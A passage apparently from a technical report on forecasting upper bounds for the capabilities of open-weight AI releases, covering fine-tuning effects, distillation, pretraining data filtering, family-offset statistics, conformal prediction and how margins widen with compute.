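For open-weight models, the relevant score is the one after fine-tuning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show that families differ much less there. Before fine-tuning, every Pythia model did no better than chance, and Qwen 1.5 looked clearly superior to Llama-2. After fine-tuning, the three families followed very similar trends. A developer who based a bound on Pythia's MMLU scores from before fine-tuning would have set it far too low.

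After fine-tuning, the share of variation that the fitted equation left unexplained fell from 5.7% to 1.1% for MMLU scores and from 9.9% to 4.2% for GSM8K scores. If the total variation stayed about the same, the typical distance from the line fell to 44% of its old value on MMLU and 65% on GSM8K. A margin of 1.0 for an untested family would then shrink to roughly 0.4 to 0.7, if the developer fits the prediction to models that have all had the same fine-tuning.

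This probably doesn't hold for every task. Anyone can download practice problems for school mathematics, but good practice material for a dangerous task may be scarce or secret, and the developer may have less of it than a later attacker. Most of these models also predate reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. The boundary for hard mathematics, described earlier, kept rising even among fine-tuned models, so preparation alone doesn't explain the gains of later families. Fine-tuning on 30 million tokens can teach a model how to answer questions about what it knows, but it can't supply everything pretraining left out.

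### Data that put a model above the trend

Training on specialised or synthetic text can put a model far above the compute trend, as it did for CodeLlama in programming and Phi on most tests. CodeLlama is also relevant to open releases, because anyone with enough code and compute could have trained Llama-2's published weights further, as Meta did. A bound for Llama-2 should therefore have covered CodeLlama's programming score.

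When a stronger model writes some of the training text, it is unclear which compute figure to use. For example, a teacher with 300 billion parameters might write 200 billion of the trillion tokens used to train a student with 3 billion parameters. Pretraining the student takes 1.8 × 10²² operations. Generating the 200 billion tokens takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 1.2 × 10²³ in total, and pretraining the teacher on 10 trillion tokens took 1.8 × 10²⁵.

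| Compute counted | Operations | Shift for family A |
|---|---|---|
| Student's pretraining only | 1.8 × 10²² | 0 |
| Adding the teacher's writing | 1.4 × 10²³ | 0.9 |
| Adding the teacher's pretraining | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 |

The first count is likely to be too low, and using the last would give the student the same predicted capability as its teacher. Because the predictions are 3.0 apart, compute is of very little use for predicting a distilled model's capabilities, and its developer needs to measure them.

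Distillation may also fail to transfer some skills. CAISI reports that Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in 2026, scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. This was the highest score of any open-weight model, but K3 was still far behind leading US models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why. A student model learns from its teacher's outputs, which contain few examples of attacks if the teacher refuses to write them. If this explains K3's low score, the score reflects a gap in its training that further training could fill.

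### Data that a developer left out

Developers can also create such gaps on purpose. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist. The stronger version removed all flagged documents, about 8% of those in pretraining and 9% of those in a final stage of training. A weaker version passed the flagged final-stage documents to a small classifier, which kept about half of them.

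The unfiltered model scored about 50% on WMDP-Bio, a four-option test of knowledge related to biological weapons, where guessing gives 25%. Filtering lowered this knowledge about as well as the best methods that suppress it after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. A forecaster using compute or general scores would have predicted the same WMDP-Bio score for both models, which would have been too high for the filtered one.

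Moonshot tried something similar with hacking. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of K3's successor. Moonshot compared the models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | −0.69 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% | 2.25 |
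| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 1.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 1.79 |

The cuts lowered the score by 0.80 on the logit scale, but the other new training had raised it by much more. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model was built on the same base as K3, with substantially more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. If Moonshot had stated a bound for K3's open weights by adding a margin of 1.0 to K3's score, the bound would have been 58%, and within months both versions of K3.1 Pro were far above that. Few others could afford that much training, but K3's weights were public, and the bound would have been meant to cover what people could do with them.

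The hacking filter probably had a limited effect because writing an attack relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Facts about particular viruses are harder to learn from other text.

### Whether fine-tuning restores it

O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning their filtered models on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps, so this is strong evidence that removing text early has a lasting effect.

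Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training. If the removed documents were of average length, the filter took more than 40 billion tokens out of pretraining, so these attacks put back less than 1% of that. Much of the removed text was harmless biology, but a well-funded group could use far more text than the researchers did. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, for example with a search tool. No defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with such information.

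Moonshot's cuts are likely easier to undo. K3.1 Pro seems to reuse K3's pretraining, so the company probably removed the hacking material only from later training. If so, the base model may still contain much of the knowledge the cuts were meant to keep out. Constantin reports that Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November 2026. Fine-tuning them on hacking tasks would show how quickly the model regains the lost 0.80.

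A low score after filtering therefore doesn't justify a smaller margin. It can justify a lower central prediction if the developer has tried hard to restore the skill and failed, but the bound then holds only for attackers with similar amounts of data and compute. For attackers with more, the score of an unfiltered version is a safer starting point. For K3.1 Pro, adding a margin of 0.5 to the released score gives a bound of 88%, which is below the 90.5% that Moonshot had already measured on the unfiltered version. Adding the same margin to the unfiltered score gives 94%.

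### What a developer could disclose

Outsiders usually know too little about the data to make these corrections. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot published K3's weights, code and data collection methods, but not the training datasets. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports Moonshot's statement that a new architecture and improved training and data recipes made training about 2.5 times as efficient as before. For family A, this gain is worth 0.40, but an outsider can't tell how much of it came from the data or which skills improved most.

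A developer could make the shift much easier to estimate without publishing the text itself:

| Disclosure | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|
| Bytes of training text, and bytes per token in each language | Compare loss and data size with older families |
| Vocabulary size, model width and how the tokenizer splits numbers | Correct the compute estimate and allow for an arithmetic offset |
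| Tokens on each subject, including questions and instructions | Compare the relevant text with what older families read |
| Each teacher model and how many tokens it wrote | Test the teacher and treat the compute estimate as too low |
| What a filter removed, and at which stage of training | Judge how much text it would take to restore the skill |
| Scores of an unfiltered version | Start the bound from the restored level |
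| Scores after fine-tuning on public task data | Remove most differences in preparation |

Suppose, for instance, that token counts by subject show that a release was trained on 300 billion tokens about computer security, and that no fitted family was trained on more than 100 billion. An outsider could then raise family A's central prediction by up to 0.5. This relies on the rough assumption that text on a subject counts as much as compute.

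The scores after fine-tuning are probably the most useful, because they reflect the data mix even if the developer keeps it secret. Outsiders can fine-tune the model themselves once the weights are public, but by then the results can't affect the decision to release them.

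## What the spread among known families says about an unseen one

If nobody has measured a release and its developer hasn't disclosed the training data, outsiders can estimate its family offset only from how much earlier families differed from one another. They can calculate a margin directly from that spread, but it will probably be too small if the earlier families aren't a fair sample of future ones.

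In a fair sample, the families are what statisticians call exchangeable, so the new one is equally likely to have any rank among the known ones. If 20 exchangeable families, including the new one, are ranked by how far they lie above a common prediction, the new one has a 5% chance of being at the top.

### Family offsets as random draws

Cai and colleagues developed the most complete model of this kind. It keeps Sloth's equation for a model's skills, with an offset for each family and the same slopes for all. But Sloth fits each family's offset as a separate constant, while Cai and colleagues treat it as a random draw from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The skills then determine an expected score on each benchmark:

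expected score = chance level + (1 − chance level) / (1 + exp(−(weights · skills + constant)))

The actual score varies around this value according to a beta distribution, which never goes below 0 or above 1. Its variance is

expected score × (1 − expected score) / (1 + φ)

where φ is higher for benchmarks with less scatter. With an expected score of 0.55 and a φ of 180, the standard deviation is 3.7 percentage points, or about 0.15 on the logit scale.

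Treating the offsets as random also changes how the model is fitted. The fitting procedure averages over 10,000 randomly drawn offsets, rather than finding the best offset for each family, and chooses the slopes, weights and covariances that make the observed scores most probable. Even a family with a single model can then contribute to the estimate of the between-family spread. This matters because the data, from both versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, cover 285 models in 170 families, or fewer than two models per family on average.

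Four skills were enough to describe the 12 benchmarks: mathematics, instruction following, common sense and logical reasoning. The researchers scaled each skill so that the family offsets have a standard deviation of 1. Dividing that by the fitted slopes converts the spread into a multiple of model size. For models trained on a trillion tokens, a difference of one standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying the number of parameters by 3.3 for common sense, 4.6 for logical reasoning, 10 for mathematics and about 190 for instruction following. The instruction-following figure is so large partly because a base model and its instruction-tuned version count as two families.

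The offsets for different skills are also correlated. A family that is unexpectedly good at logical reasoning tends to be good at mathematics and common sense too, with correlations above 0.5. So if a developer states bounds on several tasks for one release, those bounds will tend to fail together.

### Intervals for models with smaller siblings

To predict the score of a model that nobody has tested, Cai and colleagues repeat three steps many times:

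1. Draw the slopes, weights and other shared parameters from the approximate distribution of their estimates.
2. Draw the family's offset from the range of values that fit the scores of its known models.
3. Draw a score from the resulting beta distribution.

A 95% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5% of the drawn scores. A developer who needs a one-sided bound can take the 95th percentile.

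Nearly all the 95% intervals contained the true score. They were narrow on most benchmarks but wide on GPQA and MuSR. Most of their width came from the scatter in the third step rather than uncertainty about the parameters.

But these results don't show how well the method covers a wholly new family, because the training data included at least one smaller model from every tested model's family. For Llama-3-70B, it included the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, and for Qwen2-72B, three smaller Qwen2 models. The researchers removed the tested model and other models of the same size derived from it, but by the second step the method had already estimated the family's offset from the smaller models. For a family without any scores, that step would have to draw the offset from the full spread across families. The method allows this, but Cai and colleagues did not report a test of it.

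Their simulations don't test predictions of a new model's score either. They generated artificial data from their own equations, with normally distributed offsets, and checked how often confidence intervals contained the true parameters. The 95% intervals for the slopes contained the true values in 91% to 100% of repetitions, but coverage for one benchmark's constant fell to 53% with 200 families.

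A comparison in their appendix gives some idea of what a forecaster loses without the offset. These are average errors in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Compute only | Parameters and tokens | Compute and family offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| MATH Level 5 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| IFEval | 19.7 | 19.2 | 6.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23.7 | 11.8 | 6.2 |
| GPQA | 22.7 | 12.9 | 4.1 |
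| All 12 benchmarks | 14.2 | 11.0 | 4.8 |

The simple law in the last column did better than the researchers' own model, whose average error with four skills was 7.1 points. The researchers describe the tested families as excluded from this fit, but estimating a family's offset requires some of its scores, so some models from those families were presumably included.

Knowing a model's family barely reduces the prediction error on HellaSwag and MATH Level 5, but reduces it by two thirds on IFEval. The between-family spread therefore has to be measured on the task being predicted or a very similar one.

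### The margin for an unknown offset

Suppose a forecaster has data on m families and works on the logit scale. A model from a new family will differ from the central prediction for three reasons:

- The model differs from its own family's line. Call the variance of this residual σ².
- The family differs from the average family. This variance is τ², the square of the between-family spread.
- The forecaster knows the average only from m families, whose offsets don't cancel out exactly. If the forecaster knows each offset well, the average has a variance of τ²/m.

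If these errors are independent, their variances add up:

variance for an unseen family = σ² + τ² × (1 + 1/m)

The bound is then

central prediction + t × √(σ² + τ² × (1 + 1/m))

where t comes from Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution to allow for a spread estimated from few families. The part τ² + τ²/m corresponds to the medical formula in *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?*. That formula has no σ² because it concerns the true effect in a new trial, while a capability bound has to cover the score of one particular model.

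In an example with invented numbers, the central prediction is 55%, which is 0.20 on the logit scale. The residual standard deviation is 0.15, and the between-family spread, estimated from 20 families, is 0.40.

If the prediction already includes the family's known offset, the margin only has to cover the residual. The one-sided 95% margin is then 1.645 × 0.15 = 0.25, which puts the bound at 0.45, or 61%.

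If the offset is unknown, the variance is 0.15² + 0.40² × 1.05 = 0.19 and the standard deviation is 0.44. With 18 degrees of freedom, t is 1.73, so the margin is 0.76 and the bound is 0.96, or 72%. The margin is three times as large as when the offset is known, and nearly nine tenths of the variance comes from the family offset.

More families would help surprisingly little:

| Families | t | Margin | Bound |
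|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.35 | 1.09 | 78% |
| 10 | 1.86 | 0.83 | 74% |
| 20 | 1.73 | 0.76 | 72% |
| 50 | 1.68 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Unlimited | 1.645 | 0.70 | 71% |

Even with unlimited data on other families, the bound can't go below 71%, because the new family's offset is still unknown. Anchor measurements on the release can reduce that uncertainty.

The table uses m − 2 degrees of freedom, the usual choice in meta-analysis. Mátrai and colleagues point out that this choice has no convincing theoretical basis and that one widely used software package uses the normal distribution by default. The choice makes little difference with 20 families, but with five, the normal distribution would reduce the margin from 1.09 to 0.76.

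Uncertainty about the spread is a bigger problem. *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* warns that a prediction interval doesn't convey this uncertainty, which is often considerable, and recommends also reporting a confidence interval for the spread. Even if the developer had measured all 20 offsets perfectly, the 95% confidence interval for a spread of 0.40 would run from about 0.30 to 0.58. If the true spread is 0.58, the 72% bound has only about 89% coverage. A cautious developer could use 0.58, the upper end of the interval, which raises the bound to 78%.

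The spread invented for the example is close to a real one. The ten developer offsets that Mertens and colleagues estimated on MMLU-Pro have a standard deviation of 0.36, but the estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are very imprecise. The other seven have a standard deviation of 0.44, or about 0.40 after subtracting the variance due to estimation error. The residual is roughly 0.50, much larger than in the example, because it includes differences between one developer's families and between fine-tuned versions. These figures, with seven developers, give a margin of 1.3, compared with the rough 1.0 calculated earlier without the corrections for small numbers. A prediction of 55% would then need an upper bound of 82%.

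Predictions of mathematical ability probably need a wider margin, because Mertens and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile model was 186 times as compute-efficient as the 10th-percentile model on MATH Level 5, compared with 41 times on MMLU-Pro.

### A bound from past errors

The formula assumes that family offsets are normally distributed, and 20 families are too few to check the tails. Conformal prediction avoids this assumption by setting the bound directly from past errors.

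The developer runs a leave-one-family-out test, predicting the score of one model in each omitted family and recording how far the true score is above the prediction on the logit scale. This gives m errors, one per family, and the release will add another. If the families are exchangeable, each of the m + 1 errors is equally likely to be the largest, so the probability that the release's error exceeds all the known ones is at most 1 / (m + 1).

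The developer can therefore use the largest past error as the margin. For 95% confidence, 1 / (m + 1) must be no more than 0.05, which requires at least 19 families. For 99% confidence, the developer needs at least 99. With 12 families, the highest possible confidence is 12/13, or 92%, however well the curve fits. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) gives almost the same condition for observations within a single group, but counts ties differently and so needs one more observation.

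With more families, the developer can ignore some of the largest errors. The general rule is to sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position 0.95 × (m + 1), rounded up, where m is the number of families. With 19 to 38 families this is the largest error, and at 39 it becomes the second largest.

If the errors in the invented example are normally distributed, the largest of 20 averages about 0.82, which gives a bound of 73% instead of 72%. But this margin depends on a single family and often falls between 0.6 and 1.05, which gives a bound between 69% and 78%.

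The 95% is also an average over all the sets of families a developer might have had. If a developer uses the largest of 19 errors, there is a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that the bound has less than 90% coverage. To be 95% sure that the coverage is at least 95%, the developer needs 59 families, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05.

The method fails if every model is counted as a separate observation to make up for the shortage, because related models are too alike, as with the fine-tuned models behind the capability boundary. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) makes the same point about students from several classrooms. For example, 400 models from 10 families support at most a 91% bound (10/11) for a new family, though 400 independent observations would be enough for a 99% bound. The paper's method, hierarchical conformal prediction, uses all the observations but weights each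 by the size of its group. With one observation per group, it is the same as the ordinary method.

A developer of open weights should carefully choose the one observation taken from each family. A randomly chosen model from each family gives a bound for a random model from the new family. The largest error among each family's fine-tuned versions gives a bound for the best version of the release, provided people have tried about as hard to improve the older families as they will to improve the new one.

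The guarantee isn't quite exact for a leave-one-family-out test, because the prediction for the release uses m families, while each past prediction used m − 1. To make it exact, the developer can fit the curve to some families and collect errors only from others, but then the second group alone must contain 19 families.

*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends the method to a new group with a few observations, such as a survey area where interviewers have just started work. A developer who has measured two or three small models in a new family could use it only after removing the effect of size, because the method also requires observations within a group to be exchangeable, and a family's largest model is not exchangeable with its smallest. Any error in the slope used for that adjustment would remain in the result.

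### Families that are related

Both methods treat each family as if it were a separate draw. Cai and colleagues are careful not to claim that their families are "a probability sample from a finite population of all possible families".

This caution is needed because, judging by the names, about half of the 170 families in their list are versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 or Qwen2. Seven are successive versions of Calme, a fine-tuned Qwen2. The researchers had good reason to separate fine-tuned models from their base models, because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict. But a developer who pretrains a new model needs to know how much pretrained families differ, and seven fine-tuned versions of one family provide little evidence of that.

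Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, measured how useful such relationships are for prediction. They collected results for 2,934 public models and recorded which ones people had made by fine-tuning or merging others. Their simplest method predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly from the average result of its close relatives. A more elaborate one also learns each model's strengths, but penalises large differences between relatives. Using ancestry raised the correlation between predicted and true performance by up to 7 to 10 percentage points compared with methods that ignored it. This helps predict the next version of Llama 3, but it also confirms that relatives are not independent observations.

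If we count only separately pretrained families, the list of 170 shrinks to roughly 35. That is enough for a 95% conformal bound, but making its coverage reliable would take 59 families, and a 99% bound would take 99. Some of these 35 also have a lot in common. Pythia, GPT-NeoX and one version of RWKV were all trained on The Pile, and training data strongly affects what a model can do at a given loss. Other families were trained on the outputs of the same teacher model, or share training code.

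The effect on the margin depends on whether the release belongs to the same group. Suppose all the known families share part of their offset, for example because they all used similar web data. The shared part doesn't show up in the differences between them, so the observed spread is too small. Here is the earlier example with a true spread of 0.40 and different correlations between the 20 known families:

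| Correlation | Observed spread | Stated 95% bound | Real coverage for an unrelated release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 72% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 70% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 68% | 86% |

If the release shares data and teachers with the known families, its offset includes the part they have in common, and the lower bound still has 95% coverage. If the release is unlike them, the bound fails more than 5% of the time. The observed spread is therefore least reliable for a developer who has just changed the data or architecture.

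### Families that are missing

The record also leaves out unpublished models. Companies abandon disappointing training runs, so the published families are better on average, and more alike, than all the families companies train.

This selection does little harm if the release was selected in the same way. Suppose the offsets of all attempts have a spread of 0.40 and developers publish only the better half. The published offsets are then 0.32 higher on average than those of all attempts, with a spread of 0.24. Assuming a normal distribution, these figures would put the 95th percentile of published models 0.72 above the average of all attempts, when it is actually 0.78 above. Mertens and colleagues selected their ten developers in a similar way. Most qualified by having more than three models in the data and at least one score above 30% on MMLU-Pro after correction for guessing, and the others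 by having released well-known, high-performing models.

Leaving out the strongest models is especially bad for an upper bound. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because the data didn't include the compute these models use while answering. That was sensible for a study of training compute, but a developer who used the resulting spread to bound a reasoning model would have had no examples of the kind of model most likely to exceed the bound.

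Missing scores can bias a bound in the same way as missing models. Only 51 of the 170 families that Cai and colleagues used appear on both versions of the leaderboard. The researchers assume that whether a score is missing doesn't depend on the score itself once they account for the model's skills, but acknowledge that this may be wrong. For dangerous tasks it could easily be wrong, since a developer may be more willing to publish a reassuring result than an alarming one. The published scores would then tend to be lower than the missing ones, and any bound based on them would be too low.

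### How to test real coverage

A test of coverage for new families has to remove more than the model it predicts. Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that Sloth usually needs data from at least one model of the family, and the tests by Cai and colleagues had the same advantage. A stricter test would work as follows:

- Group the models by ancestry, and omit a whole group at a time, including every fine-tuned version and any model that learned from its outputs.
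- Fix the central prediction, the bound and the fine-tuning procedure before looking at the omitted group's scores.
- Fine-tune the omitted models and test them on a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one.
- Count each group once, as a failure if any of its versions exceeds the bound.

The last rule leaves few tests, which can provide only weak evidence about coverage. The ten tested models that Cai and colleagues name belong to only six pretrained families. Even if those families had been entirely new and none had exceeded its bound, the true coverage could have been as low as 61%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 20 successes out of 20, it could still be as low as 86%. Showing that coverage is at least 95% would take 59 successes without a failure.

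The test should also follow the order of release, so that the forecaster predicts each family only from earlier ones. Otherwise the forecaster may learn the effect of a new technique from a later family before predicting the first model that used it.

A simple check on exchangeability needs only 20 or so families. The researcher fits one curve to all the families, lists their errors in order of release date, and counts how often a family sets a new record for exceeding the curve. If the order doesn't matter, the first family sets a record automatically, the second has a one in two chance, the third one in three, and so on. For 20 families, the expected number of records is 3.6, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Eight records would be strong evidence that newer families are better than the curve predicts, and that the central prediction needs the correction for release date described earlier.

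## How the bound should widen with distance

The 72% bound for an unseen family is the same whether the release used twice the compute of the fitted families or a thousand times as much. This is right only if the gaps between families stay the same as models grow. If one family gains more than another from each tenfold increase in compute, a margin calculated at medium size will be too small for a very large model. A release can also differ from the fitted families in architecture or training text, and those differences have no obvious unit of distance.

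### Whether the gaps stay constant

Researchers usually express the benefit of a better design as a compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute the older design needs to reach the same loss. A constant multiplier corresponds to a constant family offset. For family A, a multiplier of 2 corresponds to an offset of 0.30 on the logit scale at any size. If the multiplier grows with compute, the families have different slopes.

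Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a large difference in slope between transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a weak level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a stronger one. When they removed four later improvements from the transformer, including its modern activation function and its way of encoding word positions, the slope hardly changed. Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so they could have missed differences that appear at larger scale.

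In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) found differences in scaling slope among transformers. One of their designs starts training with fewer layers and adds copies of trained layers partway through. Another keeps the number of layers fixed, but normalizes the signal between blocks of layers and adds back the output of an early block, a step they call a boundary operator. The gains from both designs grew with compute. Making the model deeper and narrower gave only a constant gain.

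| Change | Multiplier at smaller scale | Multiplier at larger scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 7.9 | 29 |
| Adding layers during training, with the boundary operator | 1.30 | 1.55 |
| Boundary operator alone | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Deeper, narrower model | 1.08 | 1.08 |

The last three rows compare 10¹⁸ with 10²⁰ operations. Chen and colleagues then trained a model with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times as much compute as the largest run in their fits. Its loss was 0.03 below the prediction, and it scored 38.7% on a set of benchmarks, against a predicted 38.4%. They project that the multiplier for adding layers will reach 2.7 at 10²⁵ operations, though that is almost four orders of magnitude more compute than their largest model used.

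Conflicting results about optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training, suggest that tuning explains part of the disagreement about slopes. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares 11 optimizers and reports that the advantage of the best ones over the standard AdamW shrinks to a factor of 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), three newer optimizers kept an advantage of about 1.4 up to 1.4 billion parameters, but this required scaling the learning rate and weight decay correctly with model size. With a scaling rule that works for AdamW, the advantage of Muon, one of the three, fell below 1.1 in the largest model. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) describes a variant of Muon with a speedup of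 20–30%, which grew as training got longer.

Chen and colleagues saw the same effect with architectures. When they gave the boundary-operator model the settings tuned for an ordinary transformer, its advantage in slope disappeared. A forecaster who compares published families is therefore comparing their tuning as well as their designs. If a developer tuned its small models well and its large ones badly, the fitted slope will be too flat to predict the next release if that release is tuned properly.

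Some apparent slope differences don't need a margin. Before 2022, many developers followed a rule that put too much of a growing compute budget into parameters and too little into training text. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that correcting this improved compute efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets and by much less for small models. A law with separate terms for parameters and tokens, such as Sloth's, already accounts for this misallocation.

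These multipliers give a rough range for how much slopes might differ. Family A's multiplier is projected to grow from 1.6 to 2.7 between 10²⁰ and 10²⁵ operations, which adds 0.23 on the logit scale, or 0.045 per tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate the gain from LSTMs to early transformers to a factor of 352 at about 10²² operations, which implies a slope difference of roughly 0.25 per tenfold increase. A standard deviation of 0.2 between families, the value used below, is therefore large for variations on the transformer and about right if the next release might differ from today's models as much as transformers did from LSTMs. Differences in data and fine-tuning could add to the spread.

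The estimated spread of slopes also depends on the reference models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to dense transformers, because the researchers assume that the mixture-of-experts gain is a constant factor of two. Chen and colleagues cite work in which that gain grows with compute. A developer should estimate the spread from designs that are still in use, since including LSTMs would inflate it.

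### A test on other families

In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) tested a formula on models outside the range they fitted it to. The formula predicts a score from training compute and the length of the prompt, which held up to 511 worked examples. They fitted it to 12 versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B with different limits on input length, so the training compute covers only a factor of two, from 7.8 × 10²² to 1.5 × 10²³ operations.

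They then predicted the scores of five other models. The table gives the true score minus the prediction, in percentage points, so a positive number means the model did better than predicted. The second column gives the distance from each model's compute to the nearest compute used in the fit, in tenfold steps.

| Model | Distance | Arithmetic | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.5 below | +6.6 | +26.0 | +5.9 |
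| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.3 below | +5.7 | +0.8 | −5.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 above | +6.9 | +5.1 | +1.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.7 above | −0.2 | −3.1 | −2.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.1 above | +2.4 | −9.9 | −5.4 |

Montgomery and colleagues describe this as a test over three orders of magnitude, but the compute figures in their results span slightly less than two, from 2.4 × 10²² to 2.0 × 10²⁴. They conclude that the curve tends to underpredict scores for models with little compute and slightly overpredict them for models with a lot. For the two largest models, five of the six predictions were too high. An upper bound based on this curve would probably have held for those models, but only because the curve was too steep. A slope fitted to two levels of compute so close together could easily have been too shallow instead.

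The errors are more closely related to model family than to distance from the fitted compute. Llama-2-70B is the second farthest model but belongs to the fitted family, and its average error is 1.9 points. The four models from other families have an average error of 6.8 points, although three of them are closer than Llama-2-70B. The largest error, 26 points, is for a model only half an order of magnitude away. One possible reason is that Google distilled the two smaller Gemma-2 models from a larger one, so their own compute understates what went into them. All six predictions for those two models were too low, which is consistent with this explanation.

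Five models are too few to estimate how fast errors grow with compute, but they suggest that a rule based on compute alone would set a small margin for the most dangerous case here.

### The term that uncertain slopes add

To include slopes in the margin, let x be the number of tenfold steps between the release and the compute at which the family offsets were measured. If a new family's slope differs from the average by v, its score at that distance differs by a further v × x on the logit scale. The variance of v × x is x² times the variance of v. The margin formula for an unseen family then becomes

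variance = σ² + τ² × (1 + 1/m) + x² × ω²

where ω is the standard deviation of slopes between families, and the other terms are as before. Strictly, the last term also needs a factor of about 1 + 1/m because the average slope comes from m families, but with 20 families this changes the bound by less than half a point.

The earlier example had 20 families, a residual of 0.15 and a between-family spread of 0.40. Its predicted score was 55%, and its bound for an unseen family was 72%. Suppose ω is 0.2 per tenfold increase in compute. The prediction would actually rise with compute, but keeping it at 55% shows the effect of the margin alone. After 1.5 tenfold increases, the variance is 0.19 + 2.25 × 0.04 = 0.28, the margin is 1.73 × 0.53 = 0.92, and the bound is 75%. After three, the variance is 0.55 and the bound is 82%.

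| Tenfold steps | Margin, offset unknown | Bound, offset unknown | Bound, offset known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 72% | 61% |
| 1 | 0.83 | 74% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 0.92 | 75% | 69% |
| 2 | 1.03 | 77% | 72% |
| 3 | 1.29 | 82% | 78% |

At short distances, the unknown offset matters far more than the slope. At one tenfold step, roughly the distance from Llama-2-70B to the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, the slope term makes up 17% of the variance. It exceeds the other terms combined after about 2.2 steps. At much greater distances, the margin grows by about 0.35 per step.

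The last column assumes that the developer has estimated the family's offset from an anchor measurement and that x is the distance from the anchor to the release. The anchor lowers the bound by 11 points if it is at the release's compute, but by only 4 points if it is a pilot model with a thousandth of that compute. A developer who wants a narrow margin therefore needs at least one anchor close to the final size.

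The formula also assumes that a family's slope is unrelated to its offset. If better families tend to have steeper slopes, the variance gains a term of 2 × x × correlation × τ × ω. With a correlation of 0.5, the bound at 1.5 steps rises from 75% to 79%, and with a correlation of −0.5 it falls to 71%. The correlation depends on where x starts. If the families' lines cross in the middle of the data, their offsets and slopes are unrelated there, but the steeper families are ahead at the high-compute end. Measuring x from the middle of the fitted range is therefore simplest, although it gives a release at the edge of the range a slightly wider margin.

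Estimating ω is hard because most families have few models. If a family has two models that differ threefold in compute, residuals of 0.15 alone give its fitted slope a standard error of 0.44, more than twice the true spread of 0.2. If a developer used the spread of the raw slopes as ω, they would get about 0.49, and their bound at 1.5 steps would be 84% instead of 75%. A regression that treats both offsets and slopes as random draws can separate the true spread from this noise, but needs several families with models over a wide range of sizes.

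The opposite choice is to give all families the same slope, which sets ω to zero. In the tests by Maia Polo and colleagues, shared slopes usually gave better predictions than slopes estimated from two models. But a good central prediction can still have a poor margin. Cai and colleagues also share slopes, so their intervals can widen with compute only through uncertainty about the common slope.

The trend may also bend instead of following a straight line. If the slope can change with each tenfold step by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, this adds x⁴ × 0.1² / 4 to the variance. The bound hardly changes at 1.5 steps, but at three steps it rises from 82% to 85%. Bends of this size are plausible, because Mertens and colleagues found that the slope on MMLU-Pro was less than half as steep among larger models as among smaller ones. That bend was harmless because it made large models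 weaker than a straight line would predict.

### What fitted intervals leave out

The same reasoning applies to predictions of loss. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) uses synthetic data to show how uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast band as the logarithm of compute moves away from the pilot runs. The band assumes that loss follows a power law towards a known irreducible loss. If the irreducible loss also has to be estimated, its error is correlated with the errors in the other constants. A change of optimizer or data can also change the whole curve.

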